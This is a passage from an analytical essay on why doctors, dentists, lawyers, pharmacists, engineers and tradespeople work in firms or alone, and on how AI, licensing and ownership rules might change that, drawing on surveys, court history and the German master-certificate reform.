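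Hospitals could have ended solo practice in medicine much earlier. By the early twentieth century, surgeons needed operating rooms and X-ray machines that few could afford. In much of Europe, hospitals employed their own doctors, but American hospitals let private doctors admit and treat their own patients. Charities, governments and the patients themselves paid for the buildings. Starr argues that this let doctors use expensive capital without owning it or working for its owner. The premise about capital in the argument about AI was therefore true for these doctors, because others paid for the hospitals they used.

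Doctors also fought the alternatives to solo practice. Fraternal lodges paid doctors a fixed yearly sum per member, and medical societies penalised doctors who accepted these contracts. So American doctors worked alone partly because it suited the work and partly because their profession had the power to keep it that way.

### How far solo practice has declined

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveys American doctors every two years. Becker's ASC's *How physician practice types have changed since 2012* gives the survey's figures for solo practice, and an AMA report (2026) gives those for ownership. The American Dental Association's ADA News reports similar measures for dentists. The figures for lawyers come from the American Bar Foundation, and those for pharmacists come from *A Most Egalitarian Profession* (Goldin and Katz, 2016).

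| Profession | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | In solo practice | 18.4% (2012) | 11.9% (2024) |
| Doctors | Own at least part of their practice | 61% (2008) | 35.4% (2024) |
| Dentists | In solo practice | About 67% (1999) | About 50% (2019) |
| Dentists | Own their practice | 85% (2005) | 76% (2019) |
| Lawyers in private practice | In solo practice | 49% (1980) | 49% (2005) |
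| Pharmacists | Self-employed | 40% (1966) | 5% (2011) |

The fall in solo practice among doctors is too large to be sampling error. Garvey (2025), in *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before*, says the 2024 survey questioned 5,000 doctors, while Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors continue to shift away from private practice* reports about 2,100 responses. Even with 2,100 responses, the margin of error for the solo share would be less than two percentage points.

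Small groups of doctors have also declined. The share of doctors in practices of ten or fewer fell from about 80% in the 1980s to 61.4% in 2012 and 47.4% in 2024. Most of those who left private practice seem to have gone to hospitals. Between 2012 and 2024, the share of doctors in practices wholly owned by doctors fell 17.9 percentage points, from 60.1% to 42.2%, while the share who worked in hospital-owned practices or directly for hospitals rose 17.7 points, from 29.0% to 46.7%.

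Dentists have moved away from solo practice more slowly, and it is harder to say how far they will go. According to Becker's Dental's *15 stats on dentist independence, ownership*, 34% of dentists in 2024 worked at a single location with no other dentist. That looks like a steep fall from 50% in 2019, but the figures may not be comparable because the newer measure may leave out solo dentists with two offices.

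Young dentists are much less likely to own a practice than they used to be. Becker's Dental's *Young dentists are delaying practice ownership* reports that 70% of dentists who graduated between 1996 and 2000 owned one five to nine years later, compared with 21% of those who graduated between 2016 and 2020. But according to ADA News, the newest graduates had been out of school only three to seven years when the association measured ownership, so part of the gap reflects their shorter careers. Over 80% of dentists own a practice by mid-career, regardless of cohort. The early-career figures may therefore show a delay more than a permanent change, though it is too early to know how many of the newest graduates will eventually buy a practice.

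In law, the solo share dipped to 45% in 1991 and then recovered. The American Bar Foundation's last count with this breakdown is more than twenty years old. ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025) puts the number of active American lawyers at 1.37 million, but the number working alone can't be determined from that total.

Solo lawyers can remain a steady share of the profession while producing a falling share of its output. William Henderson's *Legal Market Landscape Report* (2018), written for the State Bar of California, used census data to show that individuals and households spent nearly $7 billion less on American law firms in 2012 than in 2007, while spending by businesses and other organisations grew. Solo lawyers mostly serve individuals and large firms mostly serve businesses, so the solo share of legal output probably fell. The figures for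 the other professions also count people, not the value of their work.

### Pharmacists who stopped owning pharmacies

Pharmacy changed the most. In 1957, more than three-quarters of American pharmacists worked in independent pharmacies, as owners or employees. By 2009, 14% did, while 45% worked for chains, supermarkets and other large retailers and 30% worked in hospitals. Pharmacists were still licensed and still dispensed the drugs, and their training requirements had become stricter, from a four-year course in 1932 to a six-year doctorate by the early 2000s.

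Goldin and Katz identify three causes. First, drugstores grew and sold a wider range of goods, which favoured chains. Goldin and Katz see this as part of a general change in American retailing. The other two causes made one pharmacist a better substitute for another. Drug companies took over mixing medicines, so a pharmacist's personal skill mattered less. Computer records and insurance databases then let any pharmacist see what a customer was taking, even if the customer had always used a different pharmacist.

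Pharmacy chains won through economies of scale that came from combining hundreds of shops and selling other goods in them, rather than from putting many pharmacists in each shop. In both independent pharmacies and corporate retail stores, about 45% of pharmacists said they were the only pharmacist on duty, and roughly another 40% said they were one of two. Many pharmacists therefore still do the skilled work alone, but a firm sells it. A tool that lets one person do all the skilled work in a location may not lead that person to own the business.

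As more pharmacists became employees between 1970 and 2010, the median earnings of those working full-time rose relative to those of doctors, lawyers and vets. This doesn't prove that employment raised their pay, because an ageing population and wider insurance cover also increased demand for prescriptions. But it is evidence against the assumption that skilled people must own their business to earn well.

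The financial reward for owning a pharmacy shrank. In census data, self-employed pharmacists earned about 17% more in 1970 than employees who worked the same hours, but this premium had disappeared by about 2010. In surveys of pharmacists from 2000 to 2009, owners earned about 60% more a year than employees with similar characteristics, mostly because they worked longer hours. They earned only about 5% more per hour.

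Employees also gained more control over their hours. If a colleague can read a customer's full record, a pharmacist can go home at five without losing the customer or making the service much worse. In many professions, people who work fewer hours also earn less per hour, but in pharmacy there is now little or no such difference. Women made up about 8% of pharmacists in 1960 and 55% by 2011. Among full-time pharmacists, women's median earnings rose from 66% of men's in 1970 to 92% in 2010.

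AI could do something similar for engineers by keeping a clear record of every decision about a building. An independent engineer could then go on holiday for a week while another took over. But a company could also use the record to assign the client whichever engineer was free, just as it could send a new electrician to the old houses that an experienced one knew.

### Why doctors sold their practices

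The AMA report attributes the decline to economic pressure, mergers, administrative work and the preferences of younger doctors, and acknowledges that their effects are hard to separate. The AMA lobbies for higher payments to doctors, so it has a reason to emphasise economic pressure.

In the 2024 survey, 70.8% of doctors whose practices had been sold said the need to negotiate higher payments from insurers was an important or very important reason for the sale. Access to costly resources came next, at 64.9%, followed by help with insurers' rules and paperwork, at 63.6%. Doctors could give several reasons, so these percentages show which reasons were cited most often but not how many sales each one caused.

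A solo doctor has little bargaining power because an insurer can easily leave one doctor out of its network. According to the AMA, 97% of American metropolitan areas had highly concentrated markets for commercial health insurance in 2024, and in nearly half of them a single insurer had at least 50% of the market. A hospital group with most of a city's hospital beds can refuse a low offer and sometimes insist that an insurer include all of its hospitals and doctors or none.

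Payment rules favour hospitals as well. In 2023, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid 51% more for a patient's first preventive exam in an existing hospital outpatient department than in a doctor's own office. The AMA report also cites a study of commercial insurance in 2022, in which the total payment for an outpatient service averaged 145% more at a hospital department. The table applies that difference to a practice with 4,000 visits a year. The table's other figures are invented.

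| | Doctor's own office | Hospital department |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per visit | $100 | $245 |
| Payments per year | $400,000 | $980,000 |
| Running costs, without the doctor's pay | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Left to pay the doctor | $200,000 | $480,000 |

The hospital could pay the doctor $280,000, 40% more than the doctor earns alone, and still keep $200,000, even though its running costs are two and a half times the doctor's. If AI cut the doctor's own costs by a quarter, the doctor would earn $250,000 alone and still do better by selling the practice. So a less efficient organisation can displace an independent practice if insurers pay the organisation more for the same work.

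Not every office a hospital buys can charge the higher rate, and the government has begun to narrow the gap for some services. The AMA report also cites evidence that doctor-owned practices match or beat others on total spending and on measures such as avoidable hospital admissions. This makes it harder to argue that they declined because they gave worse care.

Medicare's payments to doctors have fallen behind costs for practices of every size. The AMA calculates that they fell by 33% relative to the cost of running a practice between 2001 and 2026. Costs rose by 63%, which implies that payments rose by about 9%. A practice that received $100 for a set of services in 2001 and spent $50 providing them would receive about $109 and spend about $82 in 2026, leaving about $27 instead of $50. A large group faces the same rates, but it can spread the cost of a billing department over many doctors.

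Doctors also took on the fixed cost of electronic records, which they had to buy to meet federal requirements, and of software for reporting the quality of their care. Cars and telephones had helped earlier doctors, with the car saving time on every visit, but much of the new software existed to satisfy insurers and regulators.

Younger doctors' preferences probably played a part too. In a 2017 survey, 92% of doctors aged 35 or under called work-life balance a priority. The average medical school debt reached $216,659 in 2025, which makes a steady salary attractive. A federal programme forgives the loans of people who work for governments or nonprofit organisations, so a young doctor who opens a private practice gives up that benefit. But such preferences don't determine how people work for their whole careers. Young dentists have also moved towards employment, yet most dentists still become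 owners later.

Outside investors account for less of the change in medicine than their publicity might suggest. Garvey reports that 6.5% of doctors worked in practices owned by private equity firms in 2024, up from 4.5% two years earlier. Hospitals employ or own the practices of seven times as many doctors.

The comparison with dentistry supports the view that payment mattered most. Solo practice has lasted longer in dentistry than in medicine, even though dentists also buy expensive equipment, keep electronic records and want their evenings free. But dentists rarely compete with hospitals, and their patients pay a large part of the bill themselves, so a dentist has less to gain from a big organisation's bargaining power. This evidence is only suggestive, because medicine and dentistry differ in many other ways.

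### Licences and ownership rules

An occupational licence limits who may do the work, while an ownership rule limits who may own the business that sells it. In a pharmacy chain with thousands of shops, for example, a licensed pharmacist has to supervise the dispensing in each shop, but shareholders own the company.

American medicine has both kinds of rule. Starr describes court decisions between 1905 and 1917 that barred companies from selling medical care to the public, even if they employed licensed doctors. The judges reasoned that a company couldn't hold a medical licence and that commercial medicine was against the public interest. Railways and mines could still employ doctors to treat their own workers. Many states still ban the corporate practice of medicine in some form, often with an exception for hospitals.

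Investors get around the ban on owning medical practices by splitting a practice into two companies. A licensed doctor owns the first, which employs the doctors who treat patients. The investors own the second, a management company that owns the equipment, rents the offices, employs the other staff and sends out the bills. The medical company pays it a fee for these services. A contract often limits the doctor-owner's right to sell the shares and lets the management company choose a new owner.

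Suppose the medical company collects $3 million a year and pays its doctors $1.4 million. A management fee of $1.6 million would then send all the profit to the investors and leave nothing for the doctor who owns the shares. The investors hold most of the residual control, even though the doctor is the legal owner.

Some states have started to restrict these arrangements. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that stops people who own or run a management company from also controlling the practices it serves, with some exceptions. Existing companies have until 2029 to comply. In June 2026, AMA delegates voted to support federal legislation against outside control of doctors' clinical decisions and of how they run their practices, according to *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026). They also backed limiting the ownership of medical practices to doctors and doctor-owned groups.

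Dentists have a similar split. Dental support organisations (DSOs) manage billing, marketing or staff for a practice, and the share of dentists affiliated with one rose from 8.8% in 2017 to 13% in 2022, according to ADA News' *More dentists affiliating with DSOs*. By 2024, more than a quarter of dentists within ten years of graduation were affiliated. But the count includes any practice where an outside organisation manages even some of the non-clinical work, so a dentist who owns the practice and only outsources its billing could be counted the same way as a dentist who works for a chain.

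Lawyers have the strictest ownership rule of the four professions. Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers to share legal fees with people who aren't lawyers, with a few exceptions. It also bars them from owning any part of a law firm. So a solo lawyer can borrow from a bank but can't sell a tenth of the practice to an outside investor to pay for software and advertising.

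Arizona abolished its version of the rule from January 2021. Companies with outside owners can apply for a special licence to practise law there, and each must appoint a lawyer responsible for compliance. The state had licensed more than a hundred by 2025, including a law firm owned by the accounting company KPMG. The number of licences doesn't show whether these companies took work from solo lawyers. Some licence holders may be small practices that wanted to share ownership with a manager or a software developer.

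### Which kind of rule protected independence

Pharmacy offers the best comparison, because every American state licenses pharmacists but almost none limits who can own a pharmacy. In the 1920s, Pennsylvania required every owner of a new pharmacy to be a pharmacist. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in 1928 in a case brought by a drugstore chain. The Court reversed itself in 1973 and allowed North Dakota to require pharmacists to own a majority of each pharmacy, but by then chains were well established in other states.

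North Dakota still has its pharmacy ownership law, which voters chose to keep in 2014. The national chains have only a small presence there, mostly through shops that were already open when the law took effect. Goldin and Katz mention that many other countries also protect pharmacies from corporate ownership. Spain requires a pharmacist to own each pharmacy. The United Kingdom has no such rule and has seen changes like those in the United States. Technology was much the same in all these places, which suggests that ownership rules can keep a business in practitioners' hands when licences alone don't.

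But an ownership rule doesn't necessarily protect people who work alone. Rule 5.4 keeps investors out of law firms but doesn't limit a firm's size, and American lawyers have built partnerships with thousands of lawyers. Doctors moved to hospitals despite the ban on corporate medicine, because many states exempted hospitals and hospitals could offer better terms.

Ownership rules also have drawbacks. They can reduce competition, and they deny independents investment that might help them keep up with larger rivals. An investor who can't buy shares may instead gain control through a management contract, which is harder for customers and regulators to see. Investors have begun to use such contracts with law firms too.

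A licence limits the number of competitors, which supports the income of everyone who holds one, including employees. A chain can't replace its pharmacist with a cheaper shop assistant, which probably helps explain why pharmacists kept earning good incomes after they stopped owning pharmacies. The licence may matter more than ownership to a practitioner who mainly wants a good income, but it offers little help to one who wants to own the business, because a large firm can hire people with the same licence.

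### AI in small practices

AI could weaken some of the causes that pushed professionals into larger organisations. Nearly two-thirds of the doctors whose practices had been sold mentioned insurers' rules and paperwork, and AI can write letters to insurers, prepare bills and summarise records. A solo doctor who saved ten hours a week on such work would have less reason to sell. But insurers can use AI too, and several proposals before the AMA's delegates in June 2026 concerned its use in deciding whether to approve a treatment or cover a patient. If insurers' software produces more refusals, the doctor may have to use the saved time for appeals. These tools also do not give a solo doctor more power to negotiate prices.

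Small law firms have been slower than large ones to adopt AI. Clio (2025), a company that sells software to law firms, found that 8% of solo lawyers and 4% of small firms had adopted AI widely or universally. Clio's *Legal Trends & Benchmarks* says that small firms were early to adopt online payments and case management software, and suggests that they may be slower with AI because they lack the money and technical staff that larger firms have. The figures show no early lead for independents, though they predate the AI agents of 2026 and solo lawyers could have caught up since then.

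AI might also change what a licence protects. Utah has run a pilot of autonomous prescribing (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Another AMA (2026) document contains a resolution calling for model legislation to prevent AI "providers" from getting their own licences. Until now, companies selling medical care have needed licensed people to provide it. If states allowed AI to prescribe without a doctor, companies could provide some of that care without one, and both independent and employed doctors would lose some of the protection their licences give them.

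## Why most engineers are employees and many tradespeople are not

Solo practice was once common among doctors but never among engineers, because American engineering developed inside companies. Plumbers and electricians have always been able to work for themselves with a van and a list of customers, though most American tradespeople are employees too.

About 8% each of American electricians (roughly 65,000 people) and plumbers (roughly 40,000) were self-employed in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* and *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. About two-thirds of each trade worked for contractors in their own line of business. Across the whole economy, the Bureau reports that 5.8% of workers were self-employed in 2025. The American rate is lower for engineers, at a few per cent, and considerably higher for carpenters. In the United Kingdom, roughly a third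 of construction workers are self-employed, though many of them work mostly as subcontractors for one building company.

None of these figures measures the share of workers in solo practice. *Small-business options* (Torpey and Roberts, 2018) points out that the Bureau counts self-employment in different ways. The 8% leaves out electricians with incorporated businesses, because the statistics treat them as employees of their own companies. It also includes some electricians who have staff.

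### How engineers became employees

By the beginning of the twentieth century, most American engineers worked for corporations, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of American Engineering*. The National Academies describe civil, mining and mechanical engineers as more likely to see themselves as consultants or entrepreneurs, while electrical and chemical engineers looked for careers in company management. The work itself may explain this difference, since a civil engineer could advise a town on one bridge and move on, while an electrical engineer needed somebody's generators and power lines to work on.

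Companies then grew, and in 1967, 54% of the engineers in American industry worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees. *Engineers in the Working Class*, an article from the radical scientists' organisation Science for the People, used this figure to argue that engineering was no longer a profession.

In *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), the historian Edwin Layton wrote that "the very essence of professionalism lies in not taking orders from an employer". Kline (2008), in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies*, says that historians have since revised and extended Layton's account of the profession, but that his book remains a classic.

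Some people claim that employees lack the autonomy to be professionals. In *Professional Autonomy* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis asked whether this is true by definition or a factual claim about how employees can behave, and how anyone could prove it. If it is a definition, then a hospital surgeon isn't a professional either, and no evidence could change that. If it is a factual claim, researchers would have to compare how often employers and clients overrule an engineer's judgement. The result isn't obvious, because a consultant who gets 80% of their income from one developer may find it harder to refuse an unsafe shortcut than an employee who could complain to a senior colleague. An engineer who wants to exercise professional judgement therefore may not have to leave the firm.

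People were predicting a boom in independent engineering before generative AI existed. About a decade ago, the British engineering consultant Knowles argued in *Where are all the freelance engineers?* that rented computing power and open-source software could free engineers from their employers, as cheap tools had already done for web designers. But Knowles noted that self-employment among British engineers had barely changed in five years, and that most engineering freelancers were contractors who sat at a client's workstation and used the client's software.

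Another British freelancer, the chemical engineer Sean Moran, blames customers' purchasing rules. In Process Industry Informer's *Freelancing as an Engineer*, he writes that large clients may demand £10 million of professional indemnity insurance and financial stability that only a big company can demonstrate. Many of his former competitors have retired or taken staff or agency jobs. This is one engineer's experience, but better design software wouldn't remove the obstacle he describes.

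### The industrial exemption

In most American states, a rule called the industrial exemption lets engineers design products for a manufacturer without a licence. *Career Success in Engineering*, a guide for students and new engineers, explains that anyone offering engineering services directly to the public does need one.

*A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) traces the first licensing law to Wyoming in 1907, where the state engineer had found that most maps submitted with irrigation applications were inaccurate. Other states followed, and from 1940 industrial companies campaigned for exemptions instead of opposing the laws outright. In 1978, only about 30% of the country's million or so practising engineers had a licence. By 2023, 38 states exempted manufacturing engineers and 32 exempted engineers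 at private utilities.

The exemption makes it easy for engineers to work as employees but harder for them to leave. Suppose an engineer has designed pumps for a manufacturer for fifteen years and now wants to advise factories on their pumps. This requires a licence because it is a service to the public. Most states require applicants to have worked under a licensed engineer, and the pump company may never have employed one. Golden (2017) says in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* that the vast majority of engineers in industry get no encouragement to become licensed. AI can help this engineer study for the exam but can't replace the missing years of supervised experience, so the premise that the law permits independent work is false for this engineer at the time of leaving.

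Golden was the director of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which wants to abolish the exemptions. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have a legal duty to put safety above everything else, including the employer's wishes. Massachusetts ended its exemption for gas companies' engineering work after a 2018 pipeline explosion killed one person and injured 21.

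*Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement from the public affairs arm of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), argues against abolishing the exemption. It argues that a properly insured company with good procedures already has enough reason to be careful, and that without the exemption, engineers whose employers operate in several states would need several licences. Abolition would burden many employees, but it would also leave more of them with the licence they need to work for themselves.

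### What a hardware product needs besides a design

An engineer can usually avoid the licensing problem by selling a product instead of advice. The pump designer might develop a battery-powered leak detector to sell to householders. AI could greatly reduce the cost of designing its circuit, software and case, but design is only one of the costs.

The engineer also needs prototypes to find out what breaks, and laboratory tests to certify that the battery and radio are safe. A factory needs tooling, such as the steel moulds that shape the plastic case. The business has to pay for stock before anyone buys it, and set money aside for warranty claims. The table uses invented figures for a first batch of 3,000 detectors that cost $30 each to make.

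| Money needed for the launch | Without AI | Design 75% cheaper | Half the prototype cost as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | $60,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Prototypes | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Safety tests and certification | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Tooling | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| First stock | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Warranty reserve | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
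| Total | $250,000 | $205,000 | $195,000 |

Making design 75% cheaper reduces the total cost of the launch by 18%, or by 22% if simulation also halves the cost of prototypes. Even if design were free, the launch would still cost $190,000. The same 75% cut would reduce the total cost of a software product with $60,000 of design and $10,000 of customer support by 64%.

For a person working alone, even the 18% may overstate how much AI reduces the capital needed. An engineer can do the design unpaid in the evenings, so the $60,000 might represent time rather than cash. The engineer then needs $190,000 in cash with or without AI. AI lets the engineer finish months earlier, but somebody still has to pay for moulds and stock.

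Ordering fewer units would save more than free design would. If a factory agreed to make 500 detectors at $45 each, the first stock would cost $22,500, a saving of $67,500, though each detector would cost 50% more. Advance orders could also pay for some of the stock. Both methods existed before AI, and they work best for people who already have customers.

### Sealing work that AI helped produce

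Engineers who design buildings or water systems for the public can't avoid licensing in this way. A licensed engineer approves drawings by signing them and adding a personal seal, and may do so only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* defines this as active involvement from conception to completion. The engineer can supervise others who make the decisions, but reviewing only the finished drawings is not enough.

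NSPE's ethics board applied this definition to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns an environmental engineer whose reports used to be checked by a mentor. After the mentor retired, the engineer turned to AI for help with a report on groundwater pollution and with plans for changes to the site.

The engineer checked the report carefully against journal articles. The board found the writing acceptable, but objected that the engineer had put the client's private information into an open AI tool and had left out technical citations. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory check, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had not been in responsible charge and had acted unethically by sealing the work.

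The case shows how the rule limits the time AI can save. Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to prepare a set of plans by hand, and eight hours to direct and properly check an AI model that drafts them. The engineer saves 12 hours. Letting an AI agent work overnight and glancing at the result for half an hour would save 19.5 hours, but it wouldn't satisfy the rule, even if the plans were correct.

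State boards have reached similar positions. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from North Carolina's licensing board, requires an engineer to be able to reproduce AI output without using any AI program. Meeting this requirement could become difficult as AI finds designs through searches too large for a person to repeat.

The most important restriction for independents is on using AI for work outside their own field. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) tells engineers not to use AI on projects where they lack established competence. The national council of licensing boards adopted the same principle in a 2025 statement. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible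 Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shares that statement with the state's engineers but notes that it isn't part of Idaho law.

A structural engineer who knows little about wet clay therefore can't use AI in place of a soil specialist and then seal the foundation design, even if the AI's advice is excellent, because the engineer isn't competent to judge it. An engineer with some experience of clay can use the same advice to work faster or catch a mistake. So where boards enforce this principle, AI can replace a colleague's labour more easily than a colleague's expertise, however capable the model is.

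Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026), in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, tell European engineers that authority to sign off work is personal and that they can't delegate it to a tool. They recommend independent review when AI influences a safety-critical design. A firm can ask another of its engineers to do the review, but a solo engineer has to hire one. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) adds that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgement.

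The professional bodies have an interest in this conclusion, because their members sell that judgement. An engineer's seal, like a pharmacist's licence, protects demand for the work but doesn't determine who employs the person doing it.

A licence number is also easy to steal. *Ethics Program* (2026), training material from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT), describes freelancers who advertise online under false profiles and issue work with fraudulent credentials, often using real engineers' licence numbers. Platforms remove the profile when victims complain, but the fraudster can create another. Customers who hear of such cases have more reason to prefer a company they know.

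### Why small businesses last in the trades

Plumbers and electricians usually need a licence too, but licences differ in what they allow. A plumber who has completed an apprenticeship and passed an exam can do many jobs without supervision. Some states require a further exam and several more years of experience for a contractor's licence. Until plumbers in those states get one, they can work alone but need an employer to sell the work.

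Once the plumber has that licence, some kinds of work suit a very small business. One or two plumbers can install the copper or plastic pipes in a house, whereas the large steel pipes in a factory usually take a crew. Wiring a new building is often easier than repairing the wiring in an old one, because the electrician can reach the wires before the walls are finished. A company can also plan the work on a hundred similar new flats in advance, which is harder with old buildings because it doesn't know what is behind the walls. Self-employed electricians often work on homes.

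As in farming, varied work limits the gains from specialisation, and hidden mistakes make it valuable for the person doing the job to own the business. But employers can supervise scattered workers to some extent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 58.4% of electricians had a supervisor in their immediate work area in 2025. Building inspectors also check some of the work, which helps employers as well as customers. Software that checks photographs could extend this supervision, as on-board computers did in trucking.

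Small firms also have some advantages over people working alone. Plumbing emergencies happen at night and at weekends, so a solo plumber must always be on call or send customers elsewhere, while five plumbers in a firm can each be on call one week in five. A reason for the trades to have many small businesses is therefore not always a reason to expect many solo ones.

### Office work and work on site

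AI can help with much of a tradesperson's office work, such as writing estimates, listing materials, checking building codes, preparing invoices and handling messages from customers, but repairs still have to happen on site. In 2025, fewer than 0.5% of electricians could routinely work from home.

Suppose an independent electrician spends 40 hours a week on site and 10 on office work. Each hour on site then takes 1.25 hours of labour. A firm with ten electricians and two office workers, all working 40 hours a week, needs 1.20 hours of labour for each hour on site. If AI does 70% of the office work for both, the independent needs 1.075 hours and the firm 1.06. The independent's disadvantage falls from about 4% to a little over 1%.

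AI tools that reduce office work can help an independent electrician catch up with a firm, even when the firm buys the same tools. But a system that did all the office work perfectly would reduce the electrician's labour by only a fifth, and the electrician might spend the extra hours with family instead of taking more customers. An investor who combines home-repair businesses faces the same limit.

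Little good evidence shows how many independent tradespeople used AI in 2025 and 2026. Construction has ranked near the bottom for AI use in the Census Bureau's regular business surveys, but those surveys cover only businesses with employees, so they miss the solo electrician who asks a chatbot about a wiring fault. Even if many do this, it hasn't visibly increased filings for new one-person construction businesses, which have stayed flat.

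### Germany's experiment with the master's certificate

A German reform offers a test of what happens when it suddenly becomes easier to start a trade business. Germany required the owner of a craft business to have a *Meister* certificate, an advanced qualification that takes time and money to earn after an apprenticeship. In 2004, the government dropped this requirement in 53 of 94 trades, according to MZES's *Occupational Licensing*. It dropped the requirement for tilers, for example, but kept it for electricians and plumbers.

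Many more people started businesses in the freed trades, and the effect was greatest among people with no vocational training. The first analysis found no change in the rate at which the self-employed gave up. If that is right, the total can keep rising for years after the number of newcomers has levelled off at a higher rate. Suppose a trade has 1,000 businesses, and each year 10% close and 100 open. If openings double to 200 a year and the closure rate stays at 10%, the total rises gradually towards 2,000.

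However, the survey data in that analysis mixed craftspeople with other workers. A later reanalysis tried to separate them and found the largest increase in trades that had dropped the requirement completely, whereas the first analysis had found similar increases in trades that had only relaxed it. The result on closures is therefore less certain than the increase in new businesses.

The European Union's enlargement in 2004 also complicates the comparison. Citizens of the ten new member countries could set up a business in Germany more easily than they could take a job there. Müller (2016), in *Economic Effects of Deregulation*, warns that the deregulated trades have no suitable control group.

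The increase in businesses did not clearly displace existing firms. According to MZES, an analysis of German social security records found no effect on average wages or employment. If the newcomers had taken a large share of existing firms' work, we would expect those firms to employ fewer people or pay them less, unless demand had also grown. The result is more consistent with many small businesses entering the market than with most work moving to independents, but averages could hide gains in some firms and losses in others.

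Evidence on prices is also indirect. Before the reform, Germany's Monopolies Commission argued that dropping the requirement could lower both prices and incomes. Fredriksen (2017) found no robust effect on incomes. A large fall in prices would probably have reduced incomes, but owners could have offset it by working more hours or cutting costs. Researchers disagree about how much the reform reduced quality and whether customers could identify good work in other ways. Rostam-Afschar (2015), in *Regulatory Effects of the Amendment to the HwO in 2004*, used three datasets to study the reform and still recommended new survey questions for evaluating such changes.

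The effect on training was clearer. An analysis of the whole craft sector found that the reform reduced vocational training in the affected trades, though it could not rule out every other cause. One explanation, given in Handwerkskammer Frankfurt-Rhein-Main's *Debate on Regulated Professions in Europe*, is that people had less reason to get a qualification once they no longer needed one to start a business, and owners without qualifications had less basis for training others. The organisation represents established craft businesses and so has an interest in keeping newcomers out, but the data support its concern about training.

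In 2020, Germany restored the certificate requirement in 12 trades, including tiling and parquet laying, to improve training and quality. These were fewer than a quarter of the trades it had freed from the requirement, and existing owners could keep their businesses without a certificate.

### Who trains the next independents

The German experience matters for AI because people who work independently usually learn their work in someone else's business. Most American electricians and plumbers spend four or five years as apprentices, with about 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training a year. Unions, trade associations and businesses sponsor these apprenticeships.

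A region with 1,000 qualified electricians, each working for 35 years after an apprenticeship of four and a half years, needs about 129 apprentices at any time to replace those who retire. If 8% of the electricians are independents who train nobody, firms need one apprentice for every seven qualified electricians they employ. If half are independents, firms need one for every four. As firms' share of the trade shrinks, they have to train more apprentices per qualified employee to keep the trade the same size, and they lose more of them to independent work afterwards.

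An independent electrician can take an apprentice, but bears all the risk alone. The apprentice still needs wages in a quiet month, and may become a local competitor after qualifying. AI could save the electrician some time by explaining the electrical code or helping the apprentice interpret a meter reading, but it can't take responsibility for a beginner working near live wires.

Engineering has a similar problem, because licensing rules depend on young engineers finding a licensed engineer to work under, and most of those jobs are in firms. HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026) reports that the research arm of an association of engineering companies concluded from interviews with 21 engineering leaders, insurers, regulators and others that firms must rethink how engineers develop judgement when AI does more of the work. Experienced engineers can leave a firm with that judgement already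 formed, but a graduate who starts alone with the same AI tools lacks the experience to check the output and has no way to get the licence.

Independents could share the cost of training by paying a levy. In British construction, larger employers already pay one to an industry training board, which gives grants to businesses that train apprentices. But extending such a levy to people who work alone would take some of the money they hoped to gain by leaving a firm.

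## What has happened to one-person businesses since 2022

If AI is drawing skilled people out of firms, more of them should be starting one-person businesses, and those businesses should be selling a growing share of what firms used to sell. The United States has detailed data on both. Applications to start a business have risen sharply since 2024, especially in office work, and most of the growth has come from people who don't seem to plan to hire. The new businesses' earnings are harder to find out, and the official figures on their share of sales end in 2023.

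### How to count one-person businesses

The most up-to-date measure is business applications, which are requests for an Employer Identification Number. An American business must have this number to hire anyone, and usually needs it to get insurance or credit. The Census Bureau publishes monthly counts of applications by sector. But many freelancers work without a number, and some applicants never sell anything.

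The Bureau flags an application as "high propensity" if the business seems likely to hire. According to *The age of the solopreneur*, a post from the payments company Stripe (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), the Bureau's model predicts hiring within two years from details such as the industry and whether the applicant plans to pay wages. Researchers can subtract the flagged applications from the total to count new solo businesses, but the count is rough because the flag is only a prediction. In the Hoover Institution interview, Davis said that a modest share of businesses with no early plans to hire eventually do, which adds up to many employers when there are several million such businesses.

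Nonemployer statistics come from tax returns, so they cover only businesses that had some income. They appear so late that in May 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) was still citing its count for 2023, which was 30,427,808. The Bureau had assumed that a business with receipts above certain cutoffs must have employees, even if the owner reported none. In 2022, it raised these cutoffs, and the number of high-earning nonemployers jumped.

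The change in cutoffs can look like growth to anyone comparing years before and after it. The Census Bureau (2024) reported 27.2 million nonemployers with $1.3 trillion in receipts for 2020, and the Census Bureau (2025) reported 29.8 million with $1.7 trillion for 2022. Receipts rose by about 31%, while the number of businesses rose by only 10%. Inflation and the recovery from the pandemic explain part of the difference, and the new cutoffs probably explain some of it too. The Bureau advises against treating the figures as a time series.

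Interviewers for the Current Population Survey contact about 60,000 households a month and ask self-employed people whether they have any paid employees, so the survey counts freelancers even if they have no identification number. It doesn't distinguish people who chose to work alone from those who couldn't find a job. Because the sample is spread over hundreds of occupations, the figures for any one occupation are based on few people.

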